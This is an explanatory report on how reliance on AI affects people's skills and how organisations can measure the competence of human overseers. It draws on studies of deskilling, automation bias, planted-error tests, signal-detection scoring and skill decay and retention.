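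The gap between people who had AI and people who didn't was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, and narrowest on questions about reading it. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. The ability to find and diagnose errors is probably the worst part of the skill for an overseer to lack, because overseers have to catch an AI's mistakes.

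The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. The four who only had it write the code averaged 39% on the quiz, and another four who kept asking it to fix or check their work averaged 24%. Seven people asked only conceptual questions and averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better scorers may already have been better programmers.

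*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested different kinds of help with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The trial covered about fifty classes, with four 90-minute sessions on material that made up about 15% of the term's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second also had a standard GPT-4 chat interface, and a third had a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers.

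The standard version raised grades on the practice problems by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. When the pupils later worked without AI, those who had used the standard version scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the hint-giving version did about as well as the textbook group. The hints therefore removed most of the harm, but the improvement in practice didn't carry over to the test. An organisation that judged its trainees by their AI-assisted work would have overestimated how much both groups had learned.

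In a newer experiment, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (*(Im)Paired Programming*, 2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used a coding agent, which edits the program itself, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users produced more accurate code in less time, but did much worse on questions about what their own code contained and how it worked. The students then had to add features without the agent. The agent users did slightly better at this because they started with better code, but they did worse once the researchers controlled for the quality of that code.

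Balepur and colleagues tested whether people understood one particular program, so their result is closer to losing track of the situation than to losing a general skill. Students with stronger coding knowledge understood their programs better in both groups. But with the agent, weaker students handed in first versions as accurate as those of stronger students, so a manager looking only at finished work could not have told them apart.

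There is less evidence about experienced software engineers. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported that when they work with AI, they break large problems into parts and step through code with a debugger less often. This suggests that they are getting less practice at diagnosing errors, but doesn't show that they have become worse at it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a field study of elite skill formation, found that newer cohorts practise in a style consistent with AI use, but could not establish that AI was the cause.

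### Trying less once the AI has gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In each, one group solved a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the answers, so participants could just ask for them. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting it right.

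| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second of the two fraction experiments is more reliable. In the first, the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, but equally weak participants in the other group stayed in because the AI helped them solve those problems. Correcting for this reduced the gap in solving between the groups from 17 points to 6, and the remaining gap in skipping could have been due to chance.

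The gap is not skill decay, because adults do not forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. Part of it comes from people giving up, but skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment even if every extra skipped problem would otherwise have been solved. Unlike the others, the people without AI had also just warmed up on a set of similar problems, seeing the correct solution whenever they made a mistake.

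In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. These two subgroups had done about equally well on a short test at the start, though participants had again chosen how to use the AI.

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. If it is brief, an overseer who has to take over suddenly might do better after a few warm-up cases. A brief effect would also distort any test of unaided skill taken straight after a morning of AI-assisted work.

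### Which studies show a lost skill

| Study | Did people have the skill before? | When they worked unaided | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes | On AI-free days, while still using AI on others | Lost skill, less effort or different patients |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Yes | After the AI had gone | No lasting loss found |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | No | After training | Possibly better learning with AI |
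| Shen and Tamkin | No | Straight after the task | Failure to acquire a skill |
| Bastani and colleagues | No | After the practice sessions | Failure to acquire a skill, mostly avoided with hints |
| Balepur and colleagues | Partly | Straight after the task | Weak grasp of one's own program |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Within minutes | A brief drop in effort, and less warm-up |

Only the Polish study suggests that AI made experts lose a skill they already had, and its result has other plausible explanations. The evidence that people fail to learn when an AI does the task for them is much stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. This pattern fits the decision model by Yang and colleagues, in which practice was worth far more to beginners than to experts.

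None of these studies tested the situation in Córdoba, where the AI takes over whole cases. The endoscopists still examined every patient, with or without marks on the screen. The closest example of handing over whole tasks involves older software. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than ten years. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Research on airline pilots' manual flying also concerns automation much older than current AI.

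Radiology has little direct evidence on skill loss, even though it uses AI widely. For ultrasound, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports no direct evidence of deskilling among the people who perform the scans, and says the concern rests on studies of other kinds of imaging and on human-factors theory. Bainbridge's argument still makes it reasonable to predict that experts will gradually lose skill over several years of reading fewer scans, but the rate has not been measured.

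### A trial that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without, in random order. But a real loss of skill might persist into the period without AI and make the two periods look more alike than they should. A stepped-wedge trial, which introduces the tool at different sites in a random order, avoids this problem because no doctor has to go back to working without AI. Sánchez mentions one in acute stroke care, so hospitals can run them.

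Suppose twelve clinics plan to adopt an AI polyp detector. All their doctors take a test without the tool at the start, and then every three months. After the first test, a lottery picks three clinics to get the tool, then three more after each later test. At the six-month test, three clinics have used it for six months, three for three months, and six not at all. If a national screening programme closes during the study, it affects all twelve clinics. A decline caused by the AI would appear only in the clinics that have the tool, and would probably grow with time.

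The tests should use recorded exams with known findings, so that a change in patients can't affect the scores. A few additions would help to separate skill from effort:

- On a random half of the tests, doctors earn a bonus for correct answers. If the bonus closes the gap, they still have the skill.
- Each test is long enough to show whether people recover after the first ten or twenty cases. A quick recovery points to rustiness or habit.
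- Some doctors stop using the tool for a month and then take the test again, to see whether any loss lasts.

The researchers could also test practice routing by randomly assigning doctors at the clinics with AI to do none, 5% or 20% of their exams without it. The Polish, Norwegian and trainee studies don't show whether any of these amounts is enough to prevent skill loss.

Such a trial would need many doctors as well as many patients. With live exams, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% requires roughly 820 exams in each group, and more after accounting for similarities between exams by the same doctor. The trial also has to start before the clinics adopt the tool, and by the final test every clinic has it, so no comparison group remains.

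### Looking for a decline in existing records

An organisation that already uses AI can look for the same pattern, starting with work its staff did without the tool. Some hospitals produce such work without having planned to, because their radiologists use "second-reader mode", reading each scan before they see the AI's marks. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of lung-nodule detection on CT, points out that this preserves radiologists' diagnostic skills. If the software saves the first reading, the hospital also has a record of unaided performance on every scan. In the studies reviewed, looking at the marks afterwards added an average of about 78 seconds per scan, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no increase.

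Elsewhere, the unaided work may come from breakdowns or from days when the tool was off. If doctors switch the AI off for cases that look easy, their unaided results will look too good. The Polish centres avoided this by using the date to determine whether the AI was on, and any clinic could avoid it with a random list of AI-free days.

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend auditing performance with AI and performance without it separately. A combined figure can hide a decline in unaided performance. Suppose a clinic's detection rate was 28% before it had AI, and is now 34% on the half of exams done with AI and 22% on the half done without it. An annual report that gave only the overall rate would still show 28%.

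The next step is to compare the same people over time, using a similar site without the tool as a control. If unaided detection falls from 28% to 22% at the clinic with AI, and from 28% to 24% at the other clinic over the same months, then four of the six percentage points were probably not caused by the AI. Data from several earlier periods also show whether the decline began before the tool arrived or followed an unusually good few months.

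The measure should be one that staff already record. Norway's endoscopy registry uses the share of exams with a polyp of at least 5 mm because this measure doesn't require waiting for a laboratory result. Inspection time is also worth recording. If detection and inspection time fall together, the clinic should first find out whether staff are rushing.

Results for individual doctors need a lot of caution because each doctor does few exams. The Polish doctors averaged about 34 unaided exams each in the later period. If a doctor's true detection rate were 28%, chance alone could easily produce an observed rate anywhere from about 13% to 43% over 34 exams. A clinic can use its records to look for a decline across the group, but assessing an individual doctor requires a test with an agreed pass mark.

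A deferral rule can also make the records misleading. Suppose radiologists get 98% of easy cases right and 80% of hard ones, and four cases in five are easy, so their overall accuracy is about 94%. If the AI takes all the easy cases, their accuracy drops to 80% without any loss of skill. To detect a real loss, the hospital has to compare cases of the same difficulty, or use parallel cases drawn at random from everything the AI now handles.

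In office work and programming, it is also hard to know whether people who were supposed to work without AI did so. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and in the next pilot about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved this by switching to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings. A company that compares its programmers' unaided work before and after adopting an AI tool may need to supervise a sample of that work.

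If no unaided work exists from before the AI was introduced, no later analysis can recover the baseline. An organisation about to adopt a tool can still collect one by saving a few hundred cases with known answers and having its staff work through them before the tool is introduced.

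## Setting and testing the skill that overseers must hold

A baseline can show whether people have got worse, but an organisation also has to decide how good they need to be. The AI Act leaves that standard open. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance checks to range from checklists to experiments. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that overseers have been trained and have a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the AI for a set time while someone counted the errors they caught. Experiments cost far more, but Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

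Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, quantify competence using signal detection theory, a standard way of measuring how well someone can tell a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, had already proposed applying this theory to people who oversee AI.

### Naming the error and the remaining evidence

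Gan and Gan's main example is a company that maintains an important software service. Staff review each change to the software with an automated analysis tool. If the tool stops working, the company plans to have experienced staff review changes without it. To test this plan, the company has to specify which error reviewers must catch, such as a change that exposes customers' records, and how soon they must catch it. It also has to list the evidence they would still have, which might be the code, some basic tests and perhaps a second tool.

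The remaining evidence may be weaker than it looks. For example, a reviewer and a second AI model might both rely on the same incorrect reference document. Reviewers' readiness also depends on why the tool fails. If it breaks down, they get their usual mix of changes, but if it fails because the software has changed in ways nobody validated the tool for, they get unfamiliar changes, and a test on familiar ones would overstate their readiness.

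The company then chooses what share of these errors reviewers must catch. It could choose the share that minimises its expected costs, but if breakdowns are rare, that may leave reviewers with very little skill when one happens. Alternatively, it could set a minimum that reviewers must meet whenever a breakdown starts. It then doesn't need to estimate how often breakdowns occur, which it can seldom do from its own records. If the company can safely hold back all changes until the tool is working again, it may not need a minimum.

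### From hit rates to d'

The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that an overseer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that they flag by mistake. Someone who flags everything has a perfect hit rate and is useless, so a measure of skill has to combine the two. The sensitivity index, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", does this:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint. Half the area lies below the midpoint, so z(50%) is 0. 5% lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the midpoint, so z(5%) is −1.645.

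Suppose every case gives a reviewer some degree of suspicion. Sound cases cluster around a low level and faulty ones around a higher level, with some overlap. The index d' is the distance between the centres of the two clusters, in standard deviations. A reviewer flags any case that raises suspicion above their threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors and raises more false alarms, but leaves d' unchanged.

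In Gan and Gan's example, reviewers without the tool catch 50% of errors with 5% false alarms. Their d' is 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. To catch 90% with the same false-alarm rate, they would need a d' of 2.926, because z(90%) is about 1.28.

A standard expressed in d' also carries over better from a test to live work than one expressed as a hit rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the best threshold for flagging a case, which depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and on the ratio of sound cases to faulty ones. That ratio is 1 in a test where half the cases are faulty, and 99 in live work where one in a hundred is. A sensible reviewer will therefore flag far less readily at work than in the test, and both their hit rate and their false-alarm rate will fall. Their d' should stay about the same, unless long stretches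 without a faulty case also make them less attentive.

### Adding up sources of evidence

Gan and Gan measure skill in d' squared because independent sources of evidence add up on that scale. If a reviewer averages four equally good, independent indications of whether a change is faulty, the random error in the average is half that of a single indication. The two clusters are then twice as far apart relative to their spread, so d' doubles and d' squared quadruples, with each indication contributing the same amount to d' squared.

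The software team's total has three parts:

- People without the specialist training would score 0.25, which means catching about 13% of errors at 5% false alarms.
- The reviewers' specialist skill adds 2.46, for an unaided total of 2.71. The square root of 2.71 is about 1.645, the d' of a team that catches 50%.
- The tool adds 6.25, for a total of 8.96. That is a d' of 2.993, and the team catches 91.1%.

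Catching 90% of errors unaided requires a d' of 2.926, which is 8.56 when squared. Subtracting the baseline of 0.25 leaves 8.31 units of specialist skill, about 3.4 times what these reviewers have. A manager who assumed that going from 50% to 90% takes slightly less than double the skill would badly underestimate the training needed.

Reviewers need less skill if the company accepts more false alarms. If it lets them wrongly hold up 20% of sound changes during a breakdown, the same reviewers catch 78.9% of errors instead of 50%.

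| Errors to catch | d' at 5% false alarms | Specialist skill needed | d' at 20% false alarms | Specialist skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.645 | 2.46 | 0.842 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 2.926 | 8.31 | 2.123 | 4.26 |
| 99% | 3.971 | 15.5 | 3.168 | 9.8 |

The team is invented, and the arithmetic depends on two assumptions that an organisation can check. The first is that reviewers' suspicion varies as much among faulty cases as among sound ones. If reviewers rate their suspicion on a scale, the ratings will show whether this is true, and the organisation can use a modified index if it isn't. The second is that the tool adds the same amount whoever uses it. If it adds more for better reviewers, human skill and the tool reinforce each other, and their contributions can't simply be added together.

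### The reserve needed while training takes effect

Reviewers who only just meet the standard when the tool fails may drop below it before any new training helps. Gan and Gan work through a case in which the required skill is 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that starts when the tool fails first helps four periods later. The existing staff have to cover the first period and the three after it. If they start at 1, their skill falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. To still have 1 in the last of these periods, they need a starting stock S that satisfies

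S × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so S = 1/0.9³ = 1.372

In general, the skill that existing staff must hold in the first period is the required skill, divided once by the share that survives each period for each later period they must cover.

The software team needs 8.31 units for 90% detection, and the multiplier of 1.372 raises this to 11.4. Adding the baseline gives a d' of 3.41, or a hit rate of about 96% at 5% false alarms. So a team that must never fall below 90% should be catching about 96% in tests before anything goes wrong. The multiplier depends heavily on the rate of loss and the lag. It rises to 1.95 with a loss of 20% per period, and to 2.09 with a loss of 10% and a lag of eight periods.

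One objection is that people who have to work without the tool get plenty of practice. Gan and Gan accept that the reserve can be smaller if this practice maintains skill, if the tool returns sooner, or if training is already under way. In their example, regular practice that adds 0.1 each period exactly replaces what people lose, so a team that starts at 1 stays at 1 with no extra reserve. The full 37% margin is for an organisation that starts training people only after a breakdown.

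An organisation can estimate the lag from how long its trainees take to become competent. This gives a cautious estimate, since people become useful before they are fully trained. The rate of loss is harder to estimate and should include skilled staff who leave.

### Running a test with planted errors

Natural errors are often too rare to test overseers on, so the organisation can plant some. Software engineers have long planted faults in programs to see whether the tests detect them, and reactor operators practise on simulated emergencies.

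For the software company, a test might use 200 past changes that independent experts have confirmed as sound. Someone plants one error of the named kind in each of 100 chosen at random. Reviewers then judge all 200 without the tool, using their normal screens and the time they would have in a real breakdown. Gaube and colleagues point out that poorly designed displays or too little time can also make people miss things, so a low score doesn't prove that reviewers lack the skill.

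A baseline matters here too, because unaided experts may be worse than the company assumes. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study that put nine major errors into each of three articles and sent the articles to peer reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. More than 400 people reviewed each article, and on average they found about three of the nine errors or fewer. If a journal later tested reviewers who used AI and found that they caught a third of major errors without it, the journal could easily mistake this for deskilling.

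A hit rate is almost impossible to interpret without a false alarm rate. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but Litvak did not measure false alarms. A hit rate of 71% means a sensitivity (d') of 2.2 if the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of sound passages, but only 0.55 if it flags half. Tests of people have the same problem. Peh and colleagues warn that scoring only hits rewards suspicion, and they place true but surprising statements beside the errors to catch people who flag anything odd.

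Cases that a test treats as sound also have to be free of errors. *To Err Is Human (2025)* tested an AI checker on AI research papers with 90 injected mistakes and measured how many of them it found. That measure left out any errors the papers already contained. In a test of people, a reviewer who correctly spotted one of those existing errors would be marked as raising a false alarm.

To plant errors in an AI's answers, Peh and colleagues first instructed the model to state a falsehood about the test materials. It refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the attempt. They now have a program insert the error after the model has replied. In another of their trials, the model received the source document and a draft with planted errors, and it corrected every error in all 15 runs. Someone who secretly used AI on an unaided test of this kind would score very well, so the test needs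 supervision.

### How many cases a test needs

With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, d' has a standard error of about 0.25 at the software team's level. If the team's true hit rate is 50% at 5% false alarms, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from about a third to about two-thirds. Using 400 sound cases instead of 100 cuts the standard error to 0.16. The extra sound cases help a great deal because 100 would produce only about five false alarms.

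Even the smaller test can distinguish a team that catches 50% of errors from one that catches 90%, but it can't detect gradual decline. In Gan and Gan's example, one period without practice lowers skill by 0.37 units, and the test measures d' squared with a standard error of about 0.8. Detecting that loss between two tests with 80% probability would require roughly 75 times as many cases in each test. Organisations will have to wait longer between tests or combine results from many people.

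Pass marks for individuals are also hard to set. If the standard is 1.645, a reviewer has to score about 2.06 across all 200 cases to show with 95% confidence that they meet it. Nearly everyone whose skill is exactly at the standard would fail with that pass mark. If the pass mark were 1.645 instead, about half of them would pass, but so would some people below the standard.

Perfect scores cause a further problem in short tests because z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11. Someone who catches all ten errors and raises no false alarms on ten sound cases then gets a d' of 3.38.

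### Testing with and without the AI

An unaided score doesn't show how people behave when the AI is on. To learn that, the organisation has to test the same people with the AI as well, and score the AI alone on the same cases. If people and the AI bring independent evidence and people use all of it, d' squared for people alone plus d' squared for the AI alone should equal d' squared for the two together.

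Suppose the software reviewers score 2.71 alone and the tool scores 6.25 alone. Together they should score 8.96 and catch 91% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. If they score only 6.76, they catch 83%, barely more than the 80% the tool would catch alone. Some of the shortfall may arise because the reviewers and the tool notice the same things, or because the tool gives only a pass or a fail, which conveys less than a graded score. The rest suggests automation bias, meaning that reviewers are deferring to the tool.

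Cases where the AI is wrong show deference more directly. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays first without AI and then, in later sessions, with results from a sham AI. On four X-rays with lung cancer that the sham AI called normal, the radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan 2.7% of the time without AI and 21–33% of the time with it. False alarms also rose on eight healthy X-rays that the sham AI called abnormal. The analysis covered only five radiologists, so the exact percentages mean little. But the radiologists had recognised nearly all of those cancers unaided, so a lack of skill can't explain the misses.

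An average over all cases can hide this. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested nine radiologists on 20 brain scans. With AI, they found 97% of aneurysms, up from 88%, and still correctly cleared 79% of healthy patients. But where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the three least experienced radiologists were certain that the spot was normal only 23% of the time, down from 63% without AI. The three most experienced radiologists stayed at 63%.

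Experience doesn't always protect people so well. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. After ten correct suggestions to build trust, the system was wrong on 12 of the last 40 mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice, and a deployed tool might have a smaller effect. They still suggest that scoring well unaided only partly protects people from deferring to AI.

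The comparison needs a condition without AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors, half received correct diagnostic advice from ChatGPT and half received advice with errors planted in three of six cases. The second group scored 14 points lower after adjustment. Because nobody worked without AI, the trial can't show how much of the gap came from being misled and how much from losing correct advice.

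Another approach, which needs only one set of cases, is to record each person's answer before and after they see the AI's. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, did this and found that accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). However, people who have just committed to an answer may defer to the AI less than they would in their ordinary work.

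The organisation can also repeat the test of the AI alone on recent cases to check whether the AI has got worse at the current work. A drop in its d' means that it has, even if nobody has reported a fault.

### What planted errors miss

Planted errors only measure how well people detect the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. About 83% of the radiologists did not notice it, though they could still have scored very well on a test of finding nodules.

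All seven errors that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's experiment were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. A person checking an AI-drafted contract also has difficulty noticing what is missing, and a test made up only of wrong statements would not reveal that difficulty.

The difficulty of the planted errors also affects the score. *Auditing AI peer reviewers (2026)* injected errors of varying severity into scientific papers, and almost every AI system it tested caught more of the blatant ones than the subtle ones. A team could therefore appear to improve because this year's planted errors were easier to catch. To compare scores over time, an organisation has to keep the difficulty constant, for instance by trying out new cases on people outside the team.

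An AI's own errors may be harder to catch than planted ones, since they tend to look plausible. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted errors. If a reviewer misses 20% of planted errors and 35% of the AI's, the ratio is 1.75, and the planted-error test understates how often they miss the AI's errors. To calculate the ratio, the organisation needs a sample of the AI's real errors, which it can get by having independent experts thoroughly check some of the AI's output. Ghanem also advises keeping the test cases secret and changing them regularly, so that nobody can prepare for them.

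Reviewers may even learn to make the AI's mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error (2026)*, people classified tissue samples with a biased AI and then without it. The prediction was that many would keep making the AI's errors, as Vicente and Matute had found earlier. A test without the AI should therefore include the kinds of error that the AI tends to miss.

### Conditions for an effective review

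A reviewer who scores a d' of 2.926 in a quiet test session will do much worse with thirty seconds per case and the AI's verdict already on the screen. Unaided skill is only one of the seven conditions Ghanem lists for effective human review, each with something measurable.

| Condition | What it requires | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task unaided and practises it on a schedule | Share of planted errors caught unaided, at regular intervals |
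| Time | The reviewer has longer than a competent person needs | Typical review time against the time available, and the length of the queue |
| Information | The reviewer sees the evidence, where it came from, how uncertain the AI is and what it is allowed to do | Gaps in the decision records |
| Judgement before verdict | The reviewer records a judgement before seeing the AI's | Share of decisions with such a record, and how often the two disagree |
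| Vigilance | The reviewer meets planted errors and varying AI reliability | Catch rate over time, and overrides compared with the AI's error rate |
| Organisational independence | The reviewer works outside the team that builds or runs the AI | Reporting lines and declared conflicts of interest |
| Power to halt | The reviewer can stop the system before harm occurs, and has practised doing so | Time taken to stop it in drills |

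Ghanem draws the list from earlier research and ran no new experiment, so nobody knows how much each condition contributes or what level is enough. Some of the measures are still easy to apply. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer has approved all of the last 400, about 20 errors have probably gone through. Ghanem thinks someone who never overrides an AI with a known error rate isn't reviewing, whatever the official process is. But overriding 5% of cases doesn't show that a reviewer is reviewing properly, because they may be overriding the wrong ones.

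Ghanem would drop individual approvals when the work moves too fast for a competent person to review each action. The AI would instead take actions that can be undone, within limits that a named person had set in advance, and people would check a sample afterwards.

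## How fast unused skill fades and how much practice keeps it

The reserve that Gan and Gan calculate for a team of reviewers depends on how fast skill fades, and they assumed a loss of 10% per period. Psychologists have studied how skill fades for more than a century. One of the first, Swift, practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes several studies of this kind, in which people were usually worse after a long break than when they had stopped, but relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it.

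In later studies, researchers test larger groups at the end of training and again after a gap without practice. They express the loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Someone who was average at the end of training and then lost one standard deviation would rank below about 84% of the newly trained group.

### Loss after a gap without practice

In 1998, Arthur and colleagues combined results from 53 articles in a well-known meta-analysis. Tatel reproduces their averages:

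| Gap without practice | Number of results | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | None |
| 1–7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

The table can't show how fast skill fades. Its rows cover different tasks and different people, and more than half the results come from gaps of a week or less, with only three from gaps of more than a year. In its figures, people lost more in two weeks than in six months to a year, which is implausible for any single skill.

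Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. The loss was 1.02 when researchers scored accuracy and 0.33 when they scored speed. Overseers mostly have to make accurate judgements, so the higher figure in each pair probably fits them better. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis, also found greater loss on tasks with heavier mental demands, but its losses were smaller overall. Tatel gives its average as 0.71 standard deviations after three to six months, about half of what Arthur and colleagues found for a similar period.

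Tatel's analysis of 457 sources estimates that, on measures of accuracy, people lost about 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, on top of an initial drop of 0.25. At that rate, they would lose about 0.5 standard deviations after three months, 1.2 after a year and 2.1 after two years. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

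If people lose the same fraction each month, losing half in 6.5 months means losing about 10% a month. Gan and Gan's 10% per period would then be roughly right if a period is one month. But they measure skill as the square of d', which falls 19% when d' falls 10%, so the same fading would be almost twice as fast on their scale.

These rates may not apply directly to overseers. Tatel included only skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube, and left out visual search, which is much of a radiologist's work. The length of the gap also explained only about 14% of the real variation between accuracy results. Accuracy declined more slowly for real-world skills than for laboratory ones, by 0.11 standard deviations per month, so the overall rate may be too high for ordinary jobs.

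Most participants in this research had also learned the skill recently. *Competence retention in safety-critical professions* (2020) reviewed 40 studies, 39 in medicine and one in aviation. Most found that competence declined over time. Retention depended on the quality of the initial training, later practice, individual differences and the complexity of the task. The reviewers could trace the decline over time in 23 of the studies. Novices who didn't practise after training lost skill faster than those who did, and faster than people with some experience.

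That is fairly reassuring about radiologists with twenty years of practice, but less so about their successors, who may start the job having read far fewer scans on their own.

### What pilots retain

Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because they are experienced professionals who have worked with automation for decades. Gan and Gan summarise a 2014 simulator study in which Casner and colleagues found that pilots who relied on automation had kept their control skills better than the mental skills needed to fly by hand. This matches the difference between physical and mental tasks in the meta-analyses. An airline that checked only how smoothly its pilots handled the controls could miss the greater decline in their mental skills.

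Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or the time since flight school did.

If this also applies to other professions, a long career is a poor guarantee of unaided skill. A hospital would need to know how many scans a radiologist had read alone in the past few months, which would be much more informative than the lifetime total. But these studies compared pilots who happened to differ in recent practice, and those who fly by hand more often may have been better at it to begin with.

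The studies also don't establish how much practice is enough. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly manually more often. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

### Short and frequent practice

*Avoiding Surgical Skill Decay*, a review of how to space surgical training, reports that people retain facts for longer when training is spread over several sessions than when it is done in one. Overseers have a further reason to spread practice out, because nobody knows when the AI will fail. Their skill therefore matters most just before the next session, when it is lowest.

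If each refresher brings people back to their full trained level, Tatel's estimates imply that just before the next one their accuracy would be about 1.2 standard deviations below that level with yearly refreshers, about 0.5 below with quarterly ones and about 0.3 below with monthly ones. Moving from yearly to quarterly practice therefore gains far more than moving from quarterly to monthly. Twelve hours of practice a year could be split into one long session, four of three hours or twelve of one hour, though a single hour may not be enough to restore anyone fully.

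Resuscitation skills can fade over long gaps. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after first certifying.

Occasional use of a skill may prevent most of the loss in accuracy. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.08 standard deviations a month across all the studies, and it fell by 0.06 a month less when people had a few chances to perform the skill during the gap than when they had none. This is the most encouraging result for practice routing in the retention research, but it rests on 83 of 829 accuracy results, and Tatel found no clear benefit for speed. The result also comes from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Tatel cites one study of physicians in which exposure to a skill correlated 0.60 with proficiency, but the better physicians may have been given more of the work.

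Tatel describes research on tank crews in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore what soldiers had forgotten after going without practice. The best interval between refresher sessions is unknown, and *Competence retention in safety-critical professions* calls for research to find it.

Taking a test is also practice. Tatel warns that this distorts studies that test the same people twice, because the first test may improve the second result. Employers would benefit from this effect, because regular unaided tests would help to maintain overseers' skill as well as measure it.

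### The share of work that keeps skill steady

An organisation that divides work between people and an AI has to decide what share to leave with people. Huang and Vishnoi offer a simple model of how that share affects skill. They measure skill from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance and 0 is the level to which an unused skill eventually falls. A person hands a share p of the cases to the AI and does the remaining 1 − p alone. Two forces then act on the person's skill:

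- Practice raises it in proportion to (1 − p) × (1 − skill), so people with more left to learn improve faster.
- Disuse lowers it in proportion to Δ × p × skill, so people with more skill have more to lose. The constant Δ is the strength of decay relative to learning.

If p stays fixed, skill settles at the level where the two forces are equal:

skill = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

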